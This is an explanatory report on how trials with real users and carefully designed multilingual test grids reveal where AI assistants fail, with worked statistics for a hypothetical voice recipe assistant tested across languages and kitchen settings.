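Trials with real users show whether people get what they need from a product, and a model's own test scores can badly overstate how often they do. In a British trial, language models working alone named a relevant illness in 95% of cases, but members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 35%. An assistant built into the record software of Kenyan clinics had better results, at least for the quality of clinicians' notes and treatment plans. Neither trial compared languages, so both are better evidence about users and workflow than about changes of language.

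### What a benchmark leaves out

A benchmark question usually contains every fact needed to answer it, and the test ends when the model replies. A real user with a headache has to decide which facts to mention, understand the reply and act on it. They may forget to say that the pain came on suddenly, or lose the connection halfway through. If a family shares a phone, a father may ask about his own cough in a conversation that began with his daughter's cough, and get advice meant for a child.

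Even a test made from real questions can leave these problems out. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected 7,143 spoken questions in Kinyarwanda from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. The researchers had trained the workers to describe cases fully and told them to record somewhere quiet. Nurses then rejected 1,534 questions, or 21%, for faults such as missing information or inaudible sound. Excluding these questions makes sense when comparing medical answers, but an assistant in a village would have to handle them too.

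Experts rated the models' answers higher than those of local doctors and nurses on a sample of the remaining questions. On a five-point scale, four models averaged only 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English. The true gap could be larger or smaller, because the experts scored different questions in each language. The average leaves out a fifth model, Meditron-70B, whose output in Kinyarwanda was unusable.

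Two Indian projects give speakers of the language a bigger role. In Samiksha, the community-built health test, users and civil society groups also help decide how to score the answers, according to *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025). *UPDESH* (2025) used Samiksha's method to collect 4,399 questions in 11 Indian languages on health, education, finance and law.

The other project, *PARIKSHA* (2024), compared people's ratings of models with those of an LLM judge. In one of its rankings, the judge gave five models a perfect score of 5, while people scored them between 4.15 and 4.95. The judge ranked one of the five, Aya-23 35B, joint first, but people ranked it ninth. The human raters only read the answers, though, so their ratings don't show whether a user would have asked the question clearly or followed the advice.

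### Four ways to study real use

Watching a few people closely is a good way to find problems nobody thought to test for. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) followed 13 people for two weeks as they sent 403 messages to a menstrual health chatbot, then interviewed them all. Earlier workshops had shown that users needed to write Urdu in Latin letters and relied on cheap data packages for social apps, so the researchers put the chatbot on WhatsApp. But 13 people are too few to estimate a failure rate.

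An observer can also change what people do. In *Voice-Based Chatbots for English Speaking Practice in Multilingual Low-Resource Indian Schools* (2026), a facilitator was present at every session, and several students said they would rather practise privately at home. The study therefore can't show how the students would manage alone. It also recommends controlled experiments on accent and speech rate, because observation could not isolate their effects.

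Usage logs cover many more people. *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* reports that users of a chatbot in rural Rwanda quickly began asking about family conflicts, sick children and market prices, topics outside the programme the chatbot was built for. A company could use such logs to choose better test questions. But logs don't normally show whether an answer helped, and they leave out people who gave up before sending a message.

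In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the product. The groups then differ in other respects only by luck, so a clear difference in outcomes is probably due to the product. However, the trial measures the effect of the whole package, including the model, the interface and any training. To measure the effect of language, researchers would have to randomise that too, for example by assigning bilingual people to use either English or Kinyarwanda.

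A staged release can come close to a randomised trial if the company chooses the first users at random. If Google had admitted households from its Gemini for Home waiting lists in random order, it could have compared their speakers with those of households still waiting, separately for each language. That would have shown whether Gemini was causing the delays or the speakers were getting worse anyway. A release that starts with volunteers or with one country can't separate these explanations nearly as well.

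### Capable models, unsuccessful users

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each received one or two of ten medical scenarios. For each scenario, they had to name conditions that might explain it and decide how urgently to seek care. Three randomly assigned groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

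The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared at each stage, in per cent.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Conversation between participant and model | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |

The control group did significantly better at naming a condition, with 1.76 times the odds of the people using models. The groups did about equally well at deciding how urgently to seek care.

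Some of the loss came from what participants left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later. More of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, but only 34% of these were correct, and participants were hardly better at picking out the right ones.

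The models also caused some of the failures. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. An invariance test could have found that fault without participants, but it could not have measured how often people ignore a correct suggestion.

Because the models were given the same scenarios with and without users, the trial is strong evidence that most of the loss arose in the interaction. It doesn't show how a change of language would affect the results. The participants were also imagining the symptoms they described, and people in real pain might describe theirs more or less carefully.

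Tests without real users did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam while people using it scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results were only weakly related to the participants' results.

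### An assistant that doesn't wait for a question

AI Consult, used by the Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi, avoids one of these problems because clinicians don't have to ask it anything. The first version required them to press a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version reached only about 60% of visits and that clinicians often ignored correct advice.

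The second version checks the notes whenever a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis. It shows green for no concerns, yellow for advice the clinician can choose to open, and red for a serious problem the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Penda had first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. Early versions showed red so often for incomplete patient histories that Penda relaxed the threshold.

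In a study of 39,849 visits, Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The effect grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Since the researchers came mainly from Penda and OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, a more independent test was important.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), reports a trial that randomly assigned 52 clinicians to use the tool and 51 to use the ordinary record software, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Some of the researchers again came from Penda, however. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the tool group and 2.0% in the control group.

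After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. Since the interval includes 1, the tool may have made no difference. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because patients were spread unevenly. At one clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 329 patients and those without it saw 24.

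Treatment rarely failed in either group, so the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. A trial would need about 21,600 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5%, and more after adjusting for each clinician treating many patients.

The tool did improve the clinicians' written work. When reviewers assessed notes from 2,000 visits, the odds that they found an appropriate diagnosis were about 1.7 times as high for clinicians who had the tool, and the same was true of the treatment plan. If the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, it might have raised these ratings by more than it improved care.

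Clinicians still disregarded much of the advice. An expert panel judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but clinicians fully followed only 20% and partly followed another 57%.

The improvement after an automatic check replaced a button suggests that workflow matters a great deal. The trial can't confirm this because it compared the complete second version with no tool. It also provides little evidence about language, because the model read what clinicians had typed rather than, for example, a patient's description of symptoms in Swahili.

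### A trial in Chinese

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the user's effect on the results in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*. They tested a Chinese-language health chatbot with 2,113 people in 11 provinces. Everyone used the same chatbot, but a randomly chosen half first received short lessons, including videos of up to 30 seconds, on topics such as how to start and end a consultation. Evaluators scored each person's awareness of their health needs from the conversations, without knowing who had taken the lessons. The average score was 2.95 with lessons and 2.34 without.

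The model and the language were the same in both groups, so the difference came from preparing the users. People aged 40 or over gained twice as much as younger people (0.76 points against 0.38), and rural people gained less than urban people (0.53 against 0.73). The trial can't show that the chatbot itself was useful, because every group used it. It also didn't measure anyone's health afterwards. The researchers report that every reply was safe and free of invented facts, which is hard to believe across more than 21,000 conversation turns.

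An earlier pilot had exposed a problem with the setting, as only 4 of 10 people in the mountains of Sichuan and Chongqing completed their consultation. Changing the model alone would probably not have fixed this. The team reduced the data the chatbot needed and made parts of it work offline. In the main trial, network trouble caused only 31 people to drop out, at similar rates in the countryside (1.7%) and in cities (1.0%).

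*Teacher Professional Development on WhatsApp and LLMs* (Cannanure, Yinkfu and colleagues, 2026) compared a WhatsApp chatbot with an online form in Cameroon. The 47 primary school teachers rated the chatbot as more usable, largely because they already knew WhatsApp. Poor connections were again an obstacle, as were the cost of prepaid data and the need for both English and French. The comparison is good evidence for choosing a familiar app, but not for choosing a particular model.

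### Three kinds of test on one product

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to combine laboratory and field tests in a programme called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing. Model testing uses fixed prompts to check what a product can do, in red-teaming people try to make it break its rules, and field testing examines how people use it normally.

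*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The tasks were to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, plan a meal, and plan a trip. NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications on a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher score means a greater risk that the product is invalid or unreliable.

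| Application and task | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because each had a different task. Within each row, however, the fixed prompts made A and B look safer than they did with ordinary users, and made C look much worse. The meal prompts may have been harder than what people would ask for themselves, since one requested hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". A company that ran only the fixed prompts could have been too confident about B and too worried about C.

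The pilot demonstrates a method more than it provides general findings. The fixed prompts were all in English, and the example scores don't compare languages. NIST's original design allowed for several thousand people in field tests, but the pilot had only 508 annotated conversations across all three levels. The conversations were also hard to score. In 111 of 741 judgements from an early round, the annotators could not tell whether the product had broken a rule. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for others who want to run such tests.

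### Results about last year's model

One objection to field trials is that the model will be obsolete before the results arrive. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* reports a March 2024 study in Nigeria that used a version of ChatGPT-3.5 last trained in 2022. Two trials of a farming chatbot will each run for more than a year and a half. The Kenyan trial, registered as *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (2025), runs from September 2025 to March 2027. The Ethiopian trial, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, covers 317 villages, uses a service in local languages, and should end in January 2028.

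Farming trials may have to wait for a harvest, but in other fields publication can cause much of the delay. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled all their patients in 12 weeks, between April and July 2025, but their article came out almost a year later. A company running its own trial could act on the results much sooner.

Accuracy figures from these trials carry over least to newer models. For example, the 0.15-point gap between English and Kinyarwanda was measured on models that their makers have since replaced. Agweyu and colleagues likewise describe their results as a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what the technology can do.

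Findings about connections and data costs should last longer, because a new model doesn't improve phone coverage in Sichuan. A new model could even make these problems worse if it needs more data or takes longer to reply. The lesson about when to interrupt a clinician should also hold for new models, since it depends on what the clinician has already told the patient.

Findings about users partly apply to new models. In Bean and colleagues' trial, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 69% of conversations on average, and participants named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, or at most half as often. If a new model always mentioned a relevant condition and people still named one only half as often, they would succeed about 50% of the time. A new model might also raise that proportion by asking better questions or suggesting fewer wrong conditions, but only a trial with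 people can show whether it does.

Repeating a trial is easier than designing the first one, because the scenarios and marking lists already exist. With about 370 responses per group, a repeat of the British trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 45%. Penda could put a new model into AI Consult without rebuilding the software. It would still need to check the alerts with a few clinicians first, because clinicians could learn to ignore red alerts if the new model showed them more often.

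## How should a test of language and context shift be built?

A good test covers every combination of the languages and settings that matter, because noise can do more harm in one language than in another. It also needs more tasks than most people expect. With 100 tasks per combination, an assistant that really succeeds 80% of the time could easily score 74% or 86%. Even if it does equally well in all 24 combinations of a test, its lowest score will tend to be about eight points below its true success rate.

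Suppose a company has built a voice assistant that guides people through recipes. It wants to know whether the assistant works in each combination of eight language varieties and three kitchen settings, which makes 24 test cells. Its testers give the assistant 100 tasks in each cell and run every task three times, for a total of 7,200 runs.

### The claim, the users and the cells

"Works in Hindi" is too vague to test. The testers instead write down a claim that could prove false: an adult cooking at home can get the right next step, quantity or timer by voice within five seconds, without touching the device. This wording excludes children and restaurant kitchens, so the results will not cover them. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends that evaluators decide why they are testing, and exactly what they are measuring, before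 they choose a test. Its guidance is for automated tests of models, but this advice applies equally well to a kitchen speaker.

The testers choose languages by how often requests are likely to fail, as well as by how many customers speak them. If 2% of customers speak a variety and 40% of their requests fail, it produces as many failed requests as a variety that 16% speak with a 5% failure rate. Nobody knows the failure rates before the test, but earlier research can suggest which languages are likely to have high ones. Okocha and Grant's finding that recognisers missed almost all the Yoruba words in mixed speech is a good reason to include Yoruba, even if few customers use it.

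The company chooses American English, Indian English, Nigerian English, Mexican Spanish, Hindi, Hindi mixed with English, Tamil and Yoruba. The three settings are a quiet kitchen, a noisy kitchen with an extractor fan running and someone else talking, and a quiet kitchen with a slow internet connection.

### Tasks and voices

Uppadhyay and colleagues recommend tests written in the language itself, but shared tasks make languages easier to compare, so the testers use both. Sixty of the 100 tasks are the same in every variety. To avoid wording that sounds translated, the testers describe a situation to native speakers instead of having them translate an English sentence. For example, a cook is halving a recipe that calls for 300 grams of flour and wants to know how much to use. The speakers ask the question in their own words, and the right answer is always 150 grams.

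The other 40 tasks in each variety come from native speakers' own cooking. Many Indian recipes count the whistles of a pressure cooker, so a Hindi speaker might ask what to do after the third whistle. A Nigerian cook might measure rice in *derica*, a cup named after a brand of tinned tomatoes. The design needs 380 different tasks (60 shared, plus 40 in each of eight varieties) and 800 spoken versions.

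Someone should try every task by hand before the test begins. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer service benchmark because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. They found that removing the faulty tasks made the agents look better at judging their own success, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

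The number of speakers matters as well as the number of tasks. If one woman records all the Tamil tasks, the score may reflect how well the recogniser handles her voice. If 5% of the variation in success comes from differences between speakers, the margin of error is multiplied by √(1 + 0.05 × (*m* − 1)), where *m* is the number of tasks each speaker records. A margin of 8 points becomes almost 15 with two speakers who record 50 tasks each, but less than 9 with 20 speakers who record five each.

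The same person should record a given task for all three settings, so that the voice doesn't change along with the setting. For the noisy kitchen, the speakers can listen to the fan through headphones while they record, because people raise their voices in noise. The testers then play the recordings through a loudspeaker in a real kitchen.

### Fixing the rules before seeing the results

A run counts as a success only if the assistant gives the right information or takes the right action, in a language the cook used, within five seconds. Where possible, the testers check the device's log instead of the wording of the reply. For example, if the cook asks for a 12-minute timer, the log should show a timer set for 12 minutes. Uppadhyay and colleagues write that measures such as exact match suit English better than languages with many word forms or unsettled spelling, and checking the log avoids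 this problem.

Testers should decide how to score some outcomes before they see the results, because otherwise they could talk themselves into discarding inconvenient failures. In the joint test of AI agents, Seah and colleagues listed the ways to pass and fail each type of task, and an agent could pass an underspecified task by asking for clarification. The recipe testers could follow this rule if they also record an answer to the assistant's likely question. Seah and colleagues marked a run "NA" when a technical failure made it impossible to judge. For a finished product, however, a server that doesn't respond is a failure from the cook's point of view. A broken loudspeaker is the testers' fault, so they should repeat the run.

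The testers also set minimum results before the first run, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends. They require 75% success in every cell and no dangerous answers. The right minimum depends partly on whether the user can notice a mistake. A cook will probably notice if the assistant suggests 150 kilograms of flour, but may not notice that it never started the timer.

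Dangerous answers need a separate count because an average hides them. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. Suppose five of the shared tasks concern hazards, such as finding a substitute for peanut butter when a child has a nut allergy. Those tasks would produce 360 runs (5 tasks × 24 cells × 3 runs), but even if every answer were safe, the test would have covered only five hazards.

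If the logs don't show whether a reply was right, the company may use an LLM judge, provided that native speakers check a sample in each language. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding test questions does not reduce the error from a judge that favours one system over another, but adding judges does. A judge that is too lenient in Yoruba causes the same sort of problem, because it stays too lenient however many Yoruba answers it grades. Extra LLM judges may not help there, because they could all miss the same clumsy Yoruba, so the human check is safer.

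### Testing the model and the whole product

The 7,200 runs test the whole product, from the microphone to the timer. A cheaper extra test gives the language model correct written transcripts of the same requests. Suppose the model succeeds on 88% of the Hindi tasks from transcripts, while the whole product succeeds on 84% in a quiet kitchen and 66% in a noisy one. The model would account for roughly 12 of the 34 failures per 100 tasks in the noisy kitchen. The other 22 would arise somewhere in the handling of sound, so a better language model alone would probably not bring Hindi in noise up to the company's minimum.

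If the assistant is a chain of separate systems, the testers should also save the recogniser's transcript and the tool call from every run, so engineers can trace each mistake. For a model that takes in audio directly, the comparison with written requests is only a rough guide, because it may process text and sound differently.

### Why every language needs every setting

A smaller plan would test all eight varieties in the quiet kitchen and only American English in the other two settings. This needs 10 cells instead of 24, but the company would have to estimate each of the remaining 14 by adding the loss from the variety to the loss from the setting. The table shows how far off those estimates could be. Scores are percentages of tasks completed.

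| | Quiet | Noisy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| American English | 92 | 86 | 6 |
| Hindi, predicted by adding the losses | 84 | 78 | 6 |
| Hindi, observed | 84 | 66 | 18 |

In the quiet kitchen, the score is 8 points lower in Hindi than in English, and noise lowers the English score by 6 points. Adding these losses predicts a score of 92 − 8 − 6 = 78 for Hindi in noise, but the observed score is 66. The extra 12-point loss is an interaction, which means that the effect of noise depends on the language. Testing each change separately would have led to the prediction that Hindi in noise passes the 75% minimum, but it fails by 9 points. Only a crossed design, which tests every language in every setting, can find all such interactions.

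Real models show interactions too. When Xu and colleagues gave five commercial models maths problems with new numbers and an irrelevant sentence, the median loss was 4.7 points in Chinese and 13.5 in Twi. Someone who measured the loss in Chinese and assumed it was the same in Twi would have underestimated it by almost nine points.

It is hard to measure an interaction precisely, because it combines the errors of four scores. If the testers treat the four cells in the table as unrelated sets of 100 tasks, with one run each, the 95% margin on the interaction is about 15 points, so a result of −12 could be due to chance alone.

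Comparing each task's result in the quiet kitchen with its result in the noisy one reduces the margin of error. Suppose that, in English, 8 tasks succeed only in the quiet kitchen and 2 only in the noisy one, while in Hindi the numbers are 21 and 3. The margin then falls to about 11 points, so the interaction probably lies between −23 and −1. This is fairly good evidence that noise reduces success more in Hindi than in English, but the size of the difference remains very uncertain.

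The size of an interaction also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or in odds, the ratio of successes to failures. In English, noise lowers the odds from 92:8 to 86:14, a fall of 47%. Cutting the Hindi odds of 84:16 by the same proportion predicts a success rate of about 74%, not 78%, so the observed 66% is only 8 points lower than expected. The usual statistical models for such results work in odds, so testers should publish the four plain percentages beside any figure for the interaction.

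### How precise are 100 tasks and three runs?

Suppose the testers get these results for Indian English in the quiet kitchen.

| Successful runs out of three | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60 |
| 2 | 25 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 0 | 5 |

Of the 300 runs, 240 succeeded, or 80%. If repeating a task always gave the same result, the repeats would add no information, and the margin of error for the 100 tasks would be 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or about 8 points. If all 300 runs were independent, the margin would be 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300), or about 4.5 points. The actual margin is nearly always between these two values.

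To find the margin of error, the testers score each task from 0 to 1 by the share of its runs that succeeded. The standard deviation of these 100 scores is about 0.29. Dividing by √100 and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.6 points. They could also repeatedly draw 100 tasks at random from the list, allowing the same task to appear more than once, and see how much the average varies. *evalci* (2026), a software library, does this while keeping each task's runs together, because treating the runs as independent makes the margin look too small.

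With these results, adding tasks would reduce the margin more than repeating each task more often. Doubling the number of tasks to 200, with three runs each, would take 600 runs and cut the margin to about 4.0 points. Running the original 100 tasks ten times each would take 1,000 runs and cut it only to 4.6. With a total of 300 runs, the margin would be 4.5 points for 300 different tasks run once each, compared with 5.6 for 100 tasks run three times each.

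The testers still need some repeats, because a single run can't show whether the assistant would do the same thing again. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the US standards institute's draft guidance treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They point out that two systems can have the same average score even if one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably, and that predictable failures are much easier to fix. Their argument is convincing for an assistant that people use every day. It doesn't establish how many repeats are needed, but three are enough to roughly separate the 60 dependable tasks in the table from the 35 erratic ones.

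Repeated runs can be more valuable for comparing two systems than for scoring one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separated the noise that comes from a model's varying answers from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. When two models answer the same questions, much of the noise from the choice of questions cancels out, and the noise from varying answers is usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, if a tester ran each problem once and compared only the overall scores, two typical models would have to differ by about 11 points for the result to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduced it to between 2 and 4.

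The right margin also depends on whether the company wants to measure accuracy on these 100 tasks or on cooking tasks in general. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the institute's 2026 guide to evaluation statistics, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy. In the Indian English example, the margin is about 3.9 points for the 100 tasks and 5.6 for similar tasks that the testers might have written instead. Customers will bring their own recipes, so the company should report the larger margin.

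*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that a tester needs nine runs of the whole benchmark for each version of an AI agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement. This calculation accounts only for variation between runs, so nine runs may show that the new version does better on those tasks but leave some doubt about whether it would do better on others.

### How many tasks does a comparison need?

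Suppose the company wants to know whether the assistant really does worse in Tamil than in Spanish, and it would care about a drop from 80% to 75%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size, which statisticians call 80% power. If the two languages have unrelated tasks with one run each, the number of tasks needed in each cell is

*n* = 7.85 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05², or about 1,090.

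The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power.

If both languages are tested on the same tasks, only the tasks with different outcomes matter to the comparison. Suppose 15% of tasks change outcome, with 10% succeeding only in Spanish and 5% only in Tamil. The number of tasks needed falls to about 7.85 × 0.15 / 0.05², or 470. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that, in real comparisons between models, pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15.

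Pairing saves fewer tasks when outcomes change more often. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) therefore recommends calculating the smallest detectable difference for each comparison, not only for each benchmark. If 30% of tasks changed outcome between Spanish and Tamil, the company would need about 940 paired tasks, nearly as many as without pairing.

Adjusting an unpaired result from a popular power calculator by hand can give the wrong sample size for a paired test. In one of Kotawala's examples, the right number of paired questions was 1,028, but applying a standard correction to the output of three well-known calculators or formulas gave 515. The calculators correctly gave the number of cases for each of two separate groups, but the correction is meant for a different quantity.

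With 100 tasks, the recipe test can reliably detect only large differences. If 15% of tasks change outcome between conditions and each task is run once, the loss from the quiet kitchen to the noisy one must be about 11 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Between languages, the testers can pair only the 60 shared tasks, so the figure rises to about 14 points. Averaging the three runs will lower both figures somewhat. A finding of "no significant difference" between Tamil and Spanish would therefore be weak evidence that the assistant works equally well in both.

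Much larger tests have the same problem. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, Kotawala judged that four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were too small for the benchmark to resolve with 80% power. The number rose to six after he accounted for models' tendency to get questions on the same subject right or wrong together.

### The worst of 24 cells

Suppose the assistant's true success rate is 80% in every cell. If repeats add no information, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of 4 points. The lowest of 24 independent scores is on average about 1.95 standard deviations below the mean, so the worst cell will show about 72% on average. If that cell is Yoruba with a slow connection, the company might spend months fixing a problem that doesn't exist.

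Testing each cell separately against the average causes a similar problem. With 24 tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 71%. Holm's method, which *evalci* includes, guards against this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. The strongest of the 24 results must reach the 0.2% level (5% divided by 24), the next strongest 5% divided by 23, and so on. Testers can also name a few main comparisons in advance and treat the rest as leads to follow up. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) did this in a crossed test, correcting its main results for the number of comparisons and labelling the others exploratory.

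The low score for Hindi in noise would still stand out under either approach. If all 24 cells were equally good, at least one would score 66 or lower less than 1% of the time.

Partial pooling gives a better estimate of how bad a low cell really is. It moves each score towards the average, and moves it further when the score is less certain or when the cells differ little from one another. The share of the distance from the average that a cell keeps is

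true variance between cells / (true variance between cells + chance variance).

Suppose the 24 scores average 80 and have a variance of 52. Chance accounts for 4², or 16, which leaves 36 for real differences. Each cell's estimate therefore keeps 36/52, or 69%, of its score's distance from the average, so the estimate for Hindi in noise moves from 66 to about 70. With 400 tasks in that cell, chance variance would be 4, the share kept would be 90%, and the estimate would be about 67. If the 24 scores had a variance of 16, chance could explain all of it, and the best estimate for every cell would be 80.

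Better versions move a score towards the value predicted from its language and setting, instead of towards the overall average. Testers can do this with a mixed model, a statistical method that estimates the effects of language, setting and individual tasks together. NIST applied mixed models to results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, and found that they gave correct estimates with narrower margins of error than simpler methods. The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions, which testers can only partly check against the data.

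Pooling can also make a score too high, as it would for Yoruba if the seven other languages had no serious problem. The testers should report the plain score beside the pooled one, and test the worst few cells again with 100 new tasks each. If the score for Hindi in noise was low partly by chance, the new score will probably be higher. If the new score is 66, the company can be fairly sure that the problem is real.

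### Which numbers to report

The table compares three invented assistants. Assistant A is the one in the example. All three perform best in the reference cell, which is American English in a quiet kitchen.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the reference cell | 92% | 60% | 92% |
| Average of 24 cells | 80% | 58% | 85% |
| Worst cell | 66% | 55% | 40% |
| Worst cell divided by reference cell | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
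| Tasks that succeed in all three runs | 60% | 35% | 70% |

A does better in its worst cell than B does in its best, so no customer would be better off with B. Yet B is by far the most robust when measured by the ratio. A company could truthfully advertise that B keeps 92% of its performance in every language and setting, even though B is a bad product.

Subtracting one score from another can also make a weak model look robust, as it did with the smallest Gemma 3. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, Qwen 3 32B fell from 89.1% to 86.5% in English and from 5.6% to 2.2% in Twi. The losses are similar, at 2.6 and 3.4 points, but at 2.2% the model is useless for maths in Twi.

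The average, by contrast, can hide a failing cell. C has the best average of the three assistants but fails most of the time in one cell. An average is still useful for comparing versions of a product, especially if the company weights each cell by how many people use it. But with that weighting, small groups barely affect the result, so the average should never be the only figure.

The last row of the table matters most to someone who relies on the assistant. With A's average of 80%, the share of tasks that succeed in all three runs could be anything from 80%, if the same tasks always failed, to about 51%, if every task failed at random one time in five. Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency remained low across all the models they tested, but an agent that fails every time would get a perfect score on their measure, so consistency alone doesn't show repeated success.

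*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always completes, sometimes completes and never completes. For the Indian English cell, that gives 60, 35 and 5. These numbers are more useful to an engineer than a single reliability score, because tasks the agent sometimes completes probably need different fixes from tasks it never completes.

The worst cell, with its margin and pooled estimate, is the best guide to whether to release the product, even if the average across the other cells is high. Hindi in noise is below the company's 75% minimum by either estimate. The company could delay Hindi, fix the recogniser, or release the Hindi version with a warning about noisy kitchens.

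### Unseen tasks and later versions

Engineers will want to use failures to improve the assistant, but the tasks they have studied are no longer a fair test. As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests using a handful of tasks for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score, with no overlap. In the recipe test, this would leave only 20 to 30 tasks per cell for the final score, with a margin of 14 to 18 points. The company should instead keep all 100 tasks for the final score and write others for tuning.

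It should also hold back another set of tasks for later versions. An outside tester has to be more careful, because sending tasks to a company's servers may reveal them. In 2026 NIST began a programme that evaluates models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Blind datasets protect against contamination better than public benchmarks, but even a secret set becomes somewhat less useful each time a company learns its score and adjusts its product.

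The company should repeat the test after any change to the model, the recogniser or the connected services. If it rents the model from another firm, it may not know about every change, so a small monthly test is also worthwhile. Rabanser and colleagues recommend retesting over time even if the agent stays the same, since the databases and services around it can change.

Rerunning the same tasks is the best way to find out whether an update made things worse. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) points out that scores on the same questions before and after a change are not independent, like repeated measurements of the same patients in a medical study. Suppose a task counts as passed if at least two of its three runs succeed, and after an update 12 of the 100 tasks in one cell newly fail and 3 newly pass. If the update had made no difference, a split at least that uneven, in either direction,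 would occur about 3.5% of the time. That would be reasonable evidence of harm if the testers had chosen that cell in advance, but across 24 cells they should expect about one such result by chance.

Fresh tasks help reveal whether engineers have tuned the assistant to the test. If a new version scores 90% on the old tasks and 78% on fresh ones of similar difficulty, they probably have.

### What it costs, and where a small team should start

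If each run takes a minute, 7,200 runs take 120 hours on one device, or 20 hours on six. The human work is likely to take longer. Writing the tasks takes about 120 hours, assuming 15 minutes for each native task and 5 minutes for each version of a shared one. Having people check a tenth of the runs, at two minutes each, adds 24 hours. The test also needs 160 speakers, 20 for each variety, and finding them may be the hardest part.

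Making every cell large enough to detect a five-point difference without pairing would take 1,090 tasks per cell and 78,480 runs. Few companies would pay for that, and few need that much precision, because a product that scores 66% in Hindi has an obvious problem whether its true success rate is 61% or 71%.

A small team can begin by running five tasks once in each of the 24 cells, 120 runs in total, and flagging any cell with two or fewer successes. This rule flags a cell with a true success rate of 20% about 94% of the time, and wrongly flags a cell at 90% less than 1% of the time. The test is good at finding a language the assistant barely understands or a setting in which it never activates, but would flag Hindi in noise, at 66%, only about 22% of the time.

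The next step is to test the reference language and the highest-risk language in both the quiet and noisy kitchens, with 100 tasks in each of the four combinations. With some luck, these 400 additional runs would be just enough to detect an interaction as large as the one in Hindi. The team can repeat 20 of the tasks in each combination twice more, adding 160 runs, to see how much the assistant's results vary on the same task. The three steps take 680 runs in total, less than a tenth of the full test.

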